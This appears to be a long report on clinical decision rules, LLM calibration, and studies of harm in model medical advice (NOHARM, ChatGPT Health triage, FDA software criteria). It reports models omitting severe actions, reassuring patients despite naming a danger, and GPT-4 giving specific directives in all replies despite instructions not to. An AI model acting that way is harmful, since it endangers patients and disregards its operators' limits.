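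Language models may have an advantage when data are scarce. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* (Bigan and Dufour, 2026), GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 received the training patients as examples in the prompt. On average, they outperformed conventional models when there were fewer than 50 training patients. However, none of the study's main measures tests calibration. Both researchers work for a company, TinyPred.

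Local training does not guarantee calibration either. *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students* compared how well GPT, Gemini and two conventional models predicted which students would screen positive for depression. All four ranked students about equally well. Logistic regression, one of the conventional models, had the worst calibration intercept, at −1.39, meaning the true odds were about a quarter of the predicted odds. The intercepts were −0.95 for GPT and −1.21 for Gemini.

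### An appendicitis score that ranks well and misstates the risk

A system for children with suspected appendicitis shows how large this kind of error can be. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles*, Bateni and Abdolali (2026) used the small language model Llama 3.1 8B to extract values from a note, and an XGBoost classifier used those values to calculate the probability of appendicitis. They trained the classifier on 580 children at a hospital in Regensburg, Germany, and tested the whole system on 202 other children from the same hospital and 301 from Düsseldorf.

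In Regensburg the AUROC was 0.982, which is close to perfect. It is probably too high for a prediction made on arrival, because the listed inputs include the length of the hospital stay, which nobody knows at that point. But the calibration intercept was −2.936, with a slope of 1.113. A prediction of 50% has odds of 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the slope has no effect:

ln(observed odds) = −2.936 + 1.113 × 0 = −2.936

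observed odds = e^(−2.936) = 0.053

observed risk = 0.053 / (1 + 0.053) = 5%

A doctor who treated the score as a probability would tell the parents that the risk of appendicitis was one in two, but the fitted line gives a risk of one in twenty. In Düsseldorf the intercept was −0.060 and the slope 0.513. The next table applies both sets of values to three predictions, assuming that Bateni and Abdolali fitted each intercept together with its slope.

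| The system's prediction | Estimated actual risk in Regensburg | Estimated actual risk in Düsseldorf |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 50% | 5% | 49% |
| 90% | 38% | 74% |

In Düsseldorf, the predictions were about right in the middle of the range, but too low at the bottom and too high at the top. A child with a predicted risk of 10% had an actual risk of more than 20%. Appendicitis was more common among the Düsseldorf children (76%, versus 43% in the Regensburg test group), which explains some of the difference between the hospitals.

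It is unclear why the system was so far off at the hospital where its classifier was trained. Bateni and Abdolali report calibration only for the complete system, so the error could come from the classifier or from values the language model misread. They advise treating the output as a relative score, not an absolute probability.

### Recalibration

The usual remedy is to fit the calibration line on local patients and use it to correct each new prediction:

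ln(corrected odds) = a + b × ln(predicted odds)

Recalibration normally leaves patients in the same order, so it can't help a model that ranks them no better than chance. Such a model needs further training or better inputs. In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026), training gpt-oss-120b on past cases lowered its calibration error from 0.127 to 0.040 and raised its AUROC from 0.699 to 0.799.

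Lee and colleagues recalibrated MedJev with 50 labelled patients, which reduced its calibration error for hospital deaths from 0.286 to about 0.03. But at a death rate of 2% to 3%, a random sample of 50 contains only about one death. That is enough to show that death is much rarer than the model predicts, but hardly enough to show whether a patient with a corrected risk of 20% really has that risk. Giving every patient the average risk would also produce a very low calibration error.

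A correction has to be tested on patients whose data were not used to fit it. Bateni and Abdolali fitted and tested theirs on the same children and got an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The fitting procedure is designed to produce those values, so they are almost no evidence of how well the correction would work for other children. Lee and colleagues used separate patients for the test.

The new patients should also come from the place where doctors will use the model. The Regensburg correction would change a Düsseldorf child's predicted risk from 50% to 5%, when the actual risk was about 49%. Corrections don't always carry over between sets of exam questions either. Lee and colleagues fitted a correction on one set, and it raised the calibration error on another from 0.071 to 0.112.

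### Why validated rules need it too

A published rule can become miscalibrated even if its text stays the same, which statisticians call drift. The risks it states are how often outcomes occurred among the patients in its studies, and those rates shift when treatments improve, when a more sensitive test finds milder disease, or when different patients start coming to the hospital.

The formula for nausea after surgery, for example, gives risks from 9% to 76%. If better anaesthetics halved everyone's odds of nausea, the formula would still rank patients correctly, but the true risks would run from 5% to 61%. Lowering the constant by ln 2 (0.69), from −2.28 to −2.97, would correct the formula without changing the weights of its four factors. Someone would have to keep recording which patients felt sick to discover that the correction was needed.

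The same monitoring is harder for a commercial chatbot because the model can change as well as the patients. Ay and colleagues could record only the name "GPT-5.5 Thinking" because the ChatGPT website gave no exact version. Simpson and colleagues saw Claude's answers about their invented spacecraft law change within about a month, under the same version name. A hospital may therefore need to recalibrate a chatbot's percentages again after a month, even if its patients have not changed.

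## Whether the rules do better than doctors' own judgement

Most of the tests described so far count any answer that differs from the rule's output as a mistake. That is fair only if patients do at least as well when the rule decides as when doctors do. Doctors often depart from rules, and researchers have checked many of these decisions against the patients' final diagnoses. The rules did worse in these comparisons than their validation studies might suggest.

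### Meehl's case for formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the best-known case for formulas in a 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. It reviewed twenty forecasting studies on topics such as academic performance and parole violations. Statistical predictions consistently beat those of skilled people, according to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*.

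Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* compares two ways of making predictions from the same data about a person. In the clinical method, someone thinks the data over, perhaps with colleagues, while the mechanical method uses an equation or another fixed procedure. Across 136 studies, the mechanical method was almost always as good or better. A meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found it about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

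One likely reason is that a formula gives a finding the same weight every time, while a person's weights can shift with fatigue or a memorable recent case. GPT-4 was similarly inconsistent, scoring chest pain with different weights in each of five chats. A formula's weights can also be based on patient outcomes, which is how TIMI came to count recent aspirin use as a sign of higher risk.

Meehl allowed exceptions. In his example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the equation. Making such exceptions is safe when the facts that justify them are rare and unmistakable, but less safe when people override the equation because of any vague misgiving.

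### Doctors and rules on the same patients

The formulas have done less well in medicine. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) includes 31 studies that applied a rule and doctors' judgement to the same patients and checked both against the final diagnosis. The studies covered 13 conditions and gave 46 comparisons.

The review compares the share of patients that rules and doctors cleared, meaning classified as not having the disease, and the share of those cleared patients who had it after all. Cleared patients could avoid further tests. In 36 of the 46 comparisons, the share of cleared patients who had the disease was similar for the rule and the doctors. It was higher for the rule in eight comparisons and lower in two, and in both of those the rule also cleared fewer patients. No rule did better than the doctors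 on both measures.

Here are six of the comparisons:

| Rule | Patients | Doctors cleared | Missed among those | Rule cleared | Missed among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wells, lung clot | 7,940 | 68% | 3.1% | 69% | 3.2% |
| Wells, lung clot | 1,038 | 43% | 7.6% | 47% | 12.6% |
| Revised Geneva, lung clot | the same 1,038 | 43% | 7.6% | 26% | 13.0% |
| PERC, lung clot | 8,138 | 67% | 3.0% | 24% | 1.3% |
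| Ottawa ankle and foot rules | 647 | 62% | 0.3% | 24% | 0.6% |
| CHALICE, children's head injuries | 1,065 | 81% | 0.5% | 54% | 1.4% |

PERC missed fewer clots than doctors did because it cleared far fewer people, which is the usual trade-off. Sanders and colleagues think most differences between rules and doctors come from the thresholds they use, and the better threshold depends on how bad a missed clot is compared with a needless scan. PERC is also an odd rule to compare with doctors' judgement, since it is meant only for patients a doctor already considers unlikely to have a clot.

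By the review's statistical tests, the revised Geneva score was the only rule that did worse than doctors on both measures. CHALICE and the Ottawa rules also had worse figures on both, but the review classes their missed shares as similar to the doctors'. The Geneva score missed about as many clots as the doctors, roughly 35, but cleared only about 270 patients, compared with their 446. Heston and Hwang used this score as the standard for judging Claude. A tester marking these doctors against it would have recorded many of their correct decisions as errors.

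The doctors' figures should also be read with some caution. In 33 of the 46 comparisons, the study had doctors record their findings in a structured way, which may have improved their judgement. In the ankle study, they probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway, so saying "no X-ray needed" had no consequences for them. Sanders and colleagues contrast this with a French randomised trial in which emergency doctors X-rayed 99.6% of patients when they decided for themselves and 79% when they applied the Ottawa rules.

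Other flaws favour the rules. Researchers often calculated the rule's result afterwards, and it was unclear whether they already knew the diagnosis. The review rated 27 of the 31 studies at high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects.

Meehl's result did not carry over, perhaps partly because a doctor at the bedside has information that a short checklist leaves out, such as how ill the patient looks. That can't be the full explanation, because the older research found formulas ahead even when clinicians could gather whatever data they preferred. The purpose of the rules may also matter. Many are deliberately crude and cautious, so that people can remember them and rarely miss anything, whereas much of the older research scored overall accuracy.

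### The judgement inside the Wells score

The comparison is even less clear for the Wells score, because 3 of its 12.5 possible points depend on the doctor's judgement. The doctor adds these 3 points if they think no other diagnosis is more likely than a lung clot. Signs of a clot in a leg vein also add 3 points. A heart rate above 100, recent surgery or immobility, and an earlier clot add 1.5 each, and coughing up blood and cancer add 1 each. One common version classes a lung clot as "unlikely" if the total is 4 or less.

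One study in the review compared the full score with that opinion alone in 607 emergency patients. When doctors judged only whether another diagnosis was more likely, they cleared 73% of patients, of whom 6.3% had a clot. The full score, with the cut-off at 4, cleared 74%, of whom 5.5% had a clot, so the other six items added very little at that cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to below 2 reduced the share of cleared patients who had a clot to 4.0%, but the score then cleared only 54% of patients.

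In eight of nine comparisons, the Wells lung-clot score and doctors missed similar shares of clots, and in the other the score missed a larger share. The score includes the doctor's opinion on whether a clot is at least as likely as any other diagnosis, and a language model that fills in the score has to supply that opinion itself. Even if the model adds up the points perfectly, the result depends partly on a judgement that nobody has validated.

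### How seldom anyone checks

Most rules are never compared with doctors' own judgement. In *Structured Clinical Decision Aids Are Seldom Compared With Subjective Physician Judgment*, Schriger, Elder and Cooper (2017) reviewed 18 years of research articles in *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and found 171 that evaluated a decision aid, a category that includes single tests as well as formal rules. Of the 131 prospective studies, 15 compared the aid with unaided doctors. For formal decision instruments, 6 of 41 studies made that comparison.

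Comparisons published elsewhere brought the total to 21, and two aids did better than doctors. ACEP Now's *Published Clinical Decision Aids May Lack Validation* (2018) identifies them as the Canadian C-Spine Rule and a neural network for chest pain that was too unwieldy for wide use. Six aids did clearly worse than doctors and the rest were about even, though the article notes that some of the ties may reflect weak study designs.

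Morgenstern (2023), in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, takes such findings as grounds for distrusting rules in general, arguing that a new rule, like a new test, should have to beat the existing standard, which is ordinary judgement. Cowley and colleagues report a related proposal to compare a rule with judgement while researchers are still deriving or validating it, since a rule that adds nothing to judgement hardly merits an impact study.

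Even a rule that only equals an experienced specialist could still help a newly qualified doctor on a night shift. The studies provide little evidence on this, because about half of those in Sanders and colleagues' review did not report how experienced the doctors were.

### Children's head injuries

For children with head injuries, doctors' unaided judgement can look at least as good as a rule. In the CHALICE comparison, doctors scanned 19% of the children, while the rule would have required scans for 46%. Yet the doctors missed about four of the 73 injuries and the rule would have missed about eight, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the researchers identified injuries from hospital records, so a child who went home without a scan and recovered from a small bleed would not have counted as a miss. This biases the comparison in the doctors' favour.

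The PECARN rule is harder to beat on safety. *Italian guidelines on the assessment and management of pediatric head injury* lists a validation at one American hospital in which the rule flagged all 21 children with important brain injuries among 1,009, with a specificity of 62%. Doctors could at best match that sensitivity, so they could improve on the rule only by using fewer scans or less observation.

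In *Validation of the PECARN clinical decision rule for children*, French doctors who used PECARN managed 217 of 1,499 children differently from what the rule advised. In about 184 of these cases they did less than it advised, for example by observing a child instead of ordering a scan. Follow-up found no important missed injuries. That is encouraging, but the true rate of missed injuries among such children could be as high as 1.6%, using the common approximation that the upper confidence limit is 3 divided by the number of patients when there are no events. Many parents would not accept that risk.

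### Two trials, one method

Accuracy studies don't measure what happens when doctors are told to use a rule. Two Canadian trials tested this with nearly identical methods. Stiell, Clement and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule*, matched 12 emergency departments in pairs and randomly assigned one of each pair to promote the neck rule. Doctors using this rule sort alert adults by risk, and ask those at low risk to turn their heads before deciding against imaging. Stiell, Clement and Grimshaw (2010), in *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule*, did the same for minor head injuries. The head rule recommends a scan if any of seven items is present, including repeated vomiting, an age of 65 or over, and a dangerous mechanism of injury.

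In both trials, the participating doctors agreed on a policy, attended a one-hour session and received pocket cards. Anyone ordering a scan also had to tick the rule's criteria on the request form or give a reason for overriding it.

| | Neck rule | Head rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,824 | 4,531 |
| Imaging where the rule was promoted, before and after | 61.7%, then 53.3% | 62.8%, then 76.2% |
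| Imaging at comparison hospitals, before and after | 52.8%, then 58.9% | 67.5%, then 74.1% |
| Forms on which doctors interpreted the rule correctly | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Scans ordered despite a negative rule | 40 of 1,672 | 141 of 909 |

Neck imaging fell at hospitals that promoted the neck rule and rose at the others. Head scans rose in both groups, and the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. Neither trial found an important missed injury in any group, so the neck rule reduced imaging with no apparent loss of safety.

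Doctors misread the two rules about equally often, so poor understanding probably doesn't explain the different results. But they went ahead with a scan against the rule's advice in 16% of completed forms for heads, compared with 2% for necks. The two trials may not have counted these cases in the same way, and some of the 141 were probably misreadings rather than deliberate overrides.

The neck rule also had more room to reduce imaging. Earlier validation work suggested that strict use of the head rule would mean scanning about 62% of patients, and the hospitals that promoted it were already scanning 62.8%. The corresponding figure for the neck rule was 56%, and the hospitals that promoted it started at 61.7%. This explains why head scans did not fall, but not why they rose. More scanners and crowded departments may have increased head scanning everywhere. A rule can also increase scanning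 legitimately if doctors had been sending home patients who met its criteria.

Curran, Brehaut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding the Canadian adult CT head rule trial*, interviewed eight doctors from four of the hospitals that had promoted the head rule. Nearly all of them thought the evidence for it was strong. But they found the criteria hard to remember on a busy shift, gave in to anxious patients, and disagreed about whether a scan speeds a patient through the department or adds an hour. Some improvised by combining steps from several head rules while believing they were following one. Eight volunteers' memories of a past trial are weak evidence, and nobody asked them the same questions about the neck rule, so the interviews can't show why the two trials differed.

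However, *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use* describes a second randomised trial in which the problem with the head rule recurred. The trial added feedback to doctors on their own scanning, and the scanning rate went from 41.5% to 39.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

### Telling errors from improvements

A model's departure from a rule may be an **error** that leaves patients worse off than following the rule would have. It may be a **justified exception**, like the broken leg, where a fact the rule doesn't consider makes its advice wrong for this patient. Or it may be an **improvement**, if the model weighs the usual findings better than the rule does. A concordance score counts all three as failures.

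When a model and a rule disagree, testers can only tell which does better from patients' outcomes, and one patient's outcome is not enough. If a group of patients has a 5% risk of a clot, 19 in 20 of them will be fine even after being wrongly sent home. Testers therefore need to look at the outcomes of all the patients for whom the model and the rule disagree.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with a suspected lung clot, and the model and the rule give the same advice for 850. Which is better depends on the other 150. The rule would test 100 of them whom the model would clear. If one of these 100 has a clot, following the model would spare 99 people an unnecessary test but miss one clot. If ten have clots, the model would be clearing a group with a 10% risk. The remaining 50 are patients whom the rule would clear and the model would test, so the model would catch any clots among them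 that the rule would miss.

Such a comparison has to be large. If the model clears patients against the rule's advice, showing that their risk is below 2% takes about 150 of them, even with no misses (3 / 150 = 2%). If they make up a tenth of all patients, the study needs 1,500. Every patient also has to get the same follow-up, whatever the model or the rule advised, or the untested patients will look healthier than they are.

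Doctors' departures from a rule whose result they knew have gone both ways. Sanders and colleagues include four studies of this kind:

| Suspected condition | Patients | Doctors who knew the rule's result: cleared, missed among those | Rule alone: cleared, missed among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg clot, in general practice | 1,002 | 21%, 1.4% | 50%, 1.4% |
| Lung clot | 277 | 53%, 5.5% | 55%, 13.2% |
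| Appendicitis | 830 | 63%, 0.0% | 66%, 4.6% |
| Neck injury, assessed by paramedics | 1,974 | 38%, 0.0% | 43%, 0.0% |

For leg clots, doctors were more cautious and sent many more patients for tests, but this did not lower the share of missed cases. For lung clots and appendicitis, their changes seem to have caught disease that the score missed. All four studies had a high risk of bias in how they followed patients or chose whom to analyse, so the size of these effects is uncertain. The direction of the effects still matters, because a benchmark that rewarded agreement with the score would have scored the doctors below the score alone every time.

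Outcomes can also show that an override was unnecessary. None of the 40 patients whose necks doctors imaged against the C-Spine Rule's advice had an injury. The doctors were supposed to record a reason on the form but rarely did, so nobody can tell which of the 40 had looked like justified exceptions at the time. A model will readily give a reason when asked, but the experiments with planted hints suggest it may not be the real one. A better check is to remove from the case the fact that supposedly justified the exception and see whether the model then follows the rule.

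### A model needs its own comparison

Doctors' success in departing from rules does not by itself justify a model in doing the same, because the doctors in these studies had examined the patients. They could notice a grey face or press on a calf a second time, whereas a model usually has only text to work from. In Heston and Hwang's experiment, the text contained only the Geneva score's own items and the fact that someone suspected a clot. Claude therefore had no extra information, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, and any departure from the rule was a different weighting of the same findings. Meehl found that formulas usually do better than human judgement when both use the same information.

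Claude's answers also changed between identical prompts, so at least some of its departures from the rules came from chance rather than insight. Doctors are also inconsistent, but the outcome studies measured their accuracy with that inconsistency included. Those results can't be applied to a model, because its errors may fall on different patients.

Doctors' results in one place also don't transfer easily to another. Among patients whom doctors had cleared, the share with clots ranged from 2.6% to 19.0% across the lung-clot studies, partly because the disease was several times more common in some studies than in others. A model could do better or worse than the doctors in any of these hospitals.

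Ay and colleagues' stroke study comes close to the needed comparison, because it tested GPT-5.5, two specialists and a published score against the same patients' outcomes. None clearly did better than the others, but the score only grades brain swelling on a scan, so it is a limited substitute for a full decision rule.

The study of 1,038 patients with suspected lung clots is another starting point, because it already has the outcomes, two scores and the doctors' own estimates for the same people. If the original records survive, researchers could give them to a model and add its judgement to the comparison. However, the model would be relying on findings that a doctor had noticed and thought worth writing down.

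## How much harm model advice could do: the NOHARM study

Patients' outcomes would best show whether a model's advice does harm, but no outcomes exist for advice that no doctor followed. Researchers can instead ask specialists how badly a patient might fare if a doctor followed the advice exactly as written. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues did this for 100 cases in *First, do NOHARM* (2025), and a revised version from July 2026 covers much newer models.

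### How the specialists rated each action

The cases are based on electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist for advice. Wu and colleagues chose ten cases from each of ten specialties and altered details to keep patients from being identified. They also made ten variants of each case by changing facts that should not affect the advice, which gave 1,100 test items.

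For each case, eight language models suggested both appropriate and inappropriate actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. After merging duplicates, the team had 4,249 actions. Three physicians from a panel of 29 then rated each action from 1 to 9.

| Rating | The action is | It is an error to | Potential harm of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Appropriate | Leave it out | Severe |
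| 8 | Appropriate | Leave it out | Moderate |
| 7 | Appropriate | Leave it out | Mild |
| 4–6 | Uncertain | – | – |
| 3 | Inappropriate | Recommend it | Mild |
| 2 | Inappropriate | Recommend it | Moderate |
| 1 | Inappropriate | Recommend it | Severe |

An error counts as severe only if all three raters considered it severe.

The tested model writes a plan in its own words, and two Gemini models match the plan to the rated actions. The Gemini models agreed with physicians on these matches (kappa 0.80) about as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.78). The main score is an F1, calculated from the precision and recall of the tested model's recommendations. Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

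Suppose a case has four appropriate actions, rated 9, 8, 7 and 7, with weights of 24, 8, 1 and 1, which total 34. A model that recommends all but the first, and nothing inappropriate, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/34, so its F1 is 0.45. If it had instead left out one of the actions rated 7, its F1 would be 0.99.

### Severe errors were mostly omissions

Across 20 general language models and four clinical search tools, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Lazarus's *A new medical AI study found the same flaw* (2026) reports that omissions made up 76.6% of harmful errors, a figure from an earlier version. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) identifies the system with 2.9% as LiSA, which AMBOSS sells. Lazarus instead reports that a rival, Doximity Ask, came first, and that the head of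 OpenEvidence objected to a competitor's "re-tests". The ranking matters little because Wu and colleagues found no significant differences in severe-error rates among the four clinical tools.

Wu and colleagues also scored a plan of doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Doing nothing can harm a patient only by omission, so only 37 of the 100 cases had an action that was severely harmful to omit. If omissions caused four-fifths of the worst system's severe errors, it left out such an action in about 20 of those 37 cases, or roughly half. The best system did so in at most 8% of them. Every system did better than inaction, but that is a low standard, because a patient who doesn't get a model's advice usually still gets a doctor's.

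Some of the omissions are debatable, because an action that a plan implies but does not state often counts as missing. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which models may not have treated as part of the question. Asking the general models for a complete plan improved their scores. Requiring all three raters to agree makes the severe omissions more credible than the mild ones.

*IatroBench* (2026) also found higher average harm scores for omission than for commission in all six models it tested. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. A Claude Opus model did the scoring and was also one of the models tested, so its own result deserves some caution.

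The four clinical tools, which search medical articles and guidelines before they answer, had the lowest error rates in NOHARM. This would fit the earlier finding that models do better when given a rule's text. But the makers of these tools have also tuned the tools' instructions for medical advice, and Wu and colleagues did not separate the effect of searching from the effect of tuning.

### Doctors with and without a model

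Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 US doctors in general fields such as family and emergency medicine. Each doctor wrote plans for two cases without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. They scored higher in both arms that allowed AI, but still below the leading models working alone.

Judging by the chat records, this may be because doctors who used a model exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4.

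The comparison favours the models in one respect, because the list of actions began as suggestions from language models and a busy doctor may not write down follow-up that seems obvious. The trial used the F1 score as its main outcome, so it is better evidence about how complete the doctors' plans were than about how often those plans would have caused severe harm. The trial did not include specialists.

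### Would following rules have prevented the harm?

NOHARM scores advice against expert ratings. It does not record whether a validated rule applied to the patient or whether the model followed one. A severe omission could occur because the model ignored a rule, because it misapplied one, or because no rule covered the case.

The last possibility may be common. Most of the cases are puzzling, low-urgency outpatient problems, whereas the Ottawa, NEXUS and HEART rules are meant for emergency departments. One published case does involve a clear recommendation. A woman with melanoma had a severe (grade 3) reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and noted that guidance is to stop after such a reaction, while Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with extra precautions.

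Additional labels could show how much of the harm involves rules. The following scheme is an inference from the way the cases are built, and Wu and colleagues have not proposed it:

1. Clinicians who have not seen the models' answers list every validated rule that the patient is eligible for. They list guideline recommendations separately.
2. A rule executor applies each rule to the facts of the case, and marks the result as open if a missing fact could change it.
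3. The clinicians mark which of the rated actions the rule recommends, which it advises against and which it does not cover.
4. Testers replace the model's advice on the covered actions with the rule's, and score the plan again.

Suppose a model makes 50 severe errors, and the replacement removes 12 of them but introduces 4 new ones. Following the rules would then have prevented a net 8 of the 50, or 16%.

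A specialist may have rated an action 9 because a rule recommends it, and any departure from the rule would then be an error by definition. The raters would therefore have to say when they had relied on a rule. Even with that information, the labels would measure only concordance. Testing adherence would require variants that reverse the rule's result, but the existing variants leave the correct advice unchanged.

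A pilot would be easy to run but small. Wu and colleagues have released 30% of the cases, and if these are typical, only about 11 of them include an action that would be severely harmful to omit. ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, which hosts the benchmark, accepts plans as free text, so testers would have to ask the models separately for the rule and values they used.

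### Urgency advice from ChatGPT Health

NOHARM tests advice written for doctors. Members of the public often just want to know how soon they need care. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that answers such questions. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it that month and published the results in *Nature Medicine*. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* calls the study the first independent safety evaluation of the product.

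The team wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without objective data such as test results. They varied the patient's demographics and circumstances in 16 ways, which produced 960 prompts. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency. According to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, three physicians independently set the correct level, so the standard was again expert opinion rather than a validated rule.

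Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) later gave the same prompts to OpenEvidence, a search tool for doctors, in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*.

| Tool | Emergencies judged less urgent than they were | Home-care cases judged more urgent than they were |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 51.6% | 64.8% |
| OpenEvidence | 12.5% | 68.0% |

The 51.6% figure is less reliable than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that it represents 33 of 64 answers on four vignettes. These seem to describe just two situations, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Ramaswamy told Medical Economics that the chatbot did well in textbook emergencies such as stroke, which the 51.6% evidently doesn't include.

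Fraile Navarro and colleagues also object that the test made the chatbot pick a letter from A to D and barred it from asking questions. They gave their own version of the asthma case to five general models, 25 times with lettered choices and 25 times with free answers. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

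This is good evidence that a forced choice can create errors, but it doesn't show that forced choices explain ChatGPT Health's errors. The team could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. Across 17 scenarios, accuracy rose only from 63.6% to 70.1% when models received ordinary patient messages and could answer freely. With the original prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care in 7 of 16 asthma answers and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis answers. Removing the restrictions from those prompts helped some models and hurt others.

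Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". That hardly answers the criticism, because someone told to wait at home may do so regardless of the product's intended use.

Other tests have found much lower rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 answers to high-risk breathing questions, and Grok 4.1 did so in 11 of 50. The questions and grading differ too much from Ramaswamy's for these results to show that models have improved, but the varying rates mean that no single rate describes chatbots in general.

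### Why plausible errors are hard to catch

Improvised advice can be harder to check than a rule because an error may appear in one answer and not in the next. When Heston and Hwang repeated the same prompt, Claude changed the risk category of about a quarter of the Geneva profiles. In NOHARM, every model performed worse on the variants, even though the changed details did not affect the correct advice. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that the next patient with the same problem will also get good advice.

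More consistent answers are not necessarily safer. When *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* reduced the randomness in a model's output, the answers became more consistent, but the model still failed to recommend urgent care for dangerous symptoms.

Some errors are also consistent across models. *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, by the start-up Cortico, tested 20 models on 900 cases, 640 of them serious. GPT-6 Astra missed 14 of the serious cases. Cortico reports that Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each missed 11 of the 25 cases of pancreatic cancer. A model with a low overall error rate can thus still miss one disease nearly half the time, and asking a second model from the same company may not help.

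Language models can give unsafe advice along with fluent, sensible reasons. Mount Sinai reports that ChatGPT Health sometimes named the danger in its explanation and still reassured the patient. Gemini's plan for the woman with melanoma included steroids, a slower infusion, checks every 15 minutes and a warning of a worse reaction. These precautions sound careful, which makes it easier to overlook that the plan gives her the drug again. The examples don't show how much a persuasive explanation lowers a reader's chance of noticing the error. Measuring that would take an experiment in which people review the same mistake with and without the explanation.

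Omissions are even harder to notice, because the reader has to know what the advice should have included. A doctor may not notice that a test is missing, and a patient may never have heard of the test. Lay users also have less information to give. OpenEvidence missed 25% of the emergencies described by symptoms alone but none of those that came with objective data, which few people have at home.

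*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a randomised study in which accuracy was lower when members of the public used a model than when the model worked alone. This result supports testing chatbots with real users, but the drop could come from what people typed as well as from errors they failed to spot.

Evidence of actual injury is scarcer. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found that tools underestimated urgency in 2% to 17.2% of assessments, but no study attributed a serious adverse event to AI triage. This is somewhat reassuring, although a patient who stays home on a chatbot's advice and gets worse may never mention the chatbot to the hospital.

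## Whether following rules should be a condition of deployment

US law does not require medical software to follow validated clinical decision rules. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers a program's purpose, its users and the kind of advice it gives when deciding whether to treat it as a medical device. Makers of most higher-risk devices need the FDA's permission to sell them.

### The US test for decision-support software

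The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads that law, though the guidance is not binding. To fall outside the definition, software must meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
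- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or a published guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Under FDA's interpretation, a program that gives a doctor one specific instruction fails the third criterion. But FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria.

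Urgency matters more here than whether the advice follows a published rule. This leniency can apply to software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a care pathway, but not to software that does the same for acute back pain after an injury. FDA also lists software as a device if it uses reported ST changes and cardiac enzyme results to find patients who may be having a heart attack. A program that applied the HEART score in an emergency department would therefore probably count as a device, even if it never made a mistake. FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the basis of the advice and is more likely to over-rely on an automated suggestion, a tendency known as automation bias.

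For the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that makers give the date or version of any guideline they use, flag missing inputs, and describe the patients in the underlying data. It also suggests showing how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria. The recommendations would make it easier to check whether software had followed a rule, but they do not require it to follow one. FDA accepts machine learning as a basis for recommendations if the maker describes the method and its validation well enough for a doctor to assess them.

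### General chatbots and intended use

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep a chatbot on the unregulated side of this line. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to support a professional's judgement without giving specific directives, especially in emergencies. They described five emergencies to the models, including a stroke and an opioid overdose, and repeated each description five times.

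GPT-4 gave a specific diagnosis or treatment in all 25 of its replies, and Llama-3 did so in 52% of its replies. Adding 48 examples from FDA's guidance to the prompt did not change these overall rates. On non-urgent preventive care, neither model's final answers gave advice that would count as a device function. The models are old and the test used FDA's 2022 guidance, but time-critical advice is still a device function under the current version.

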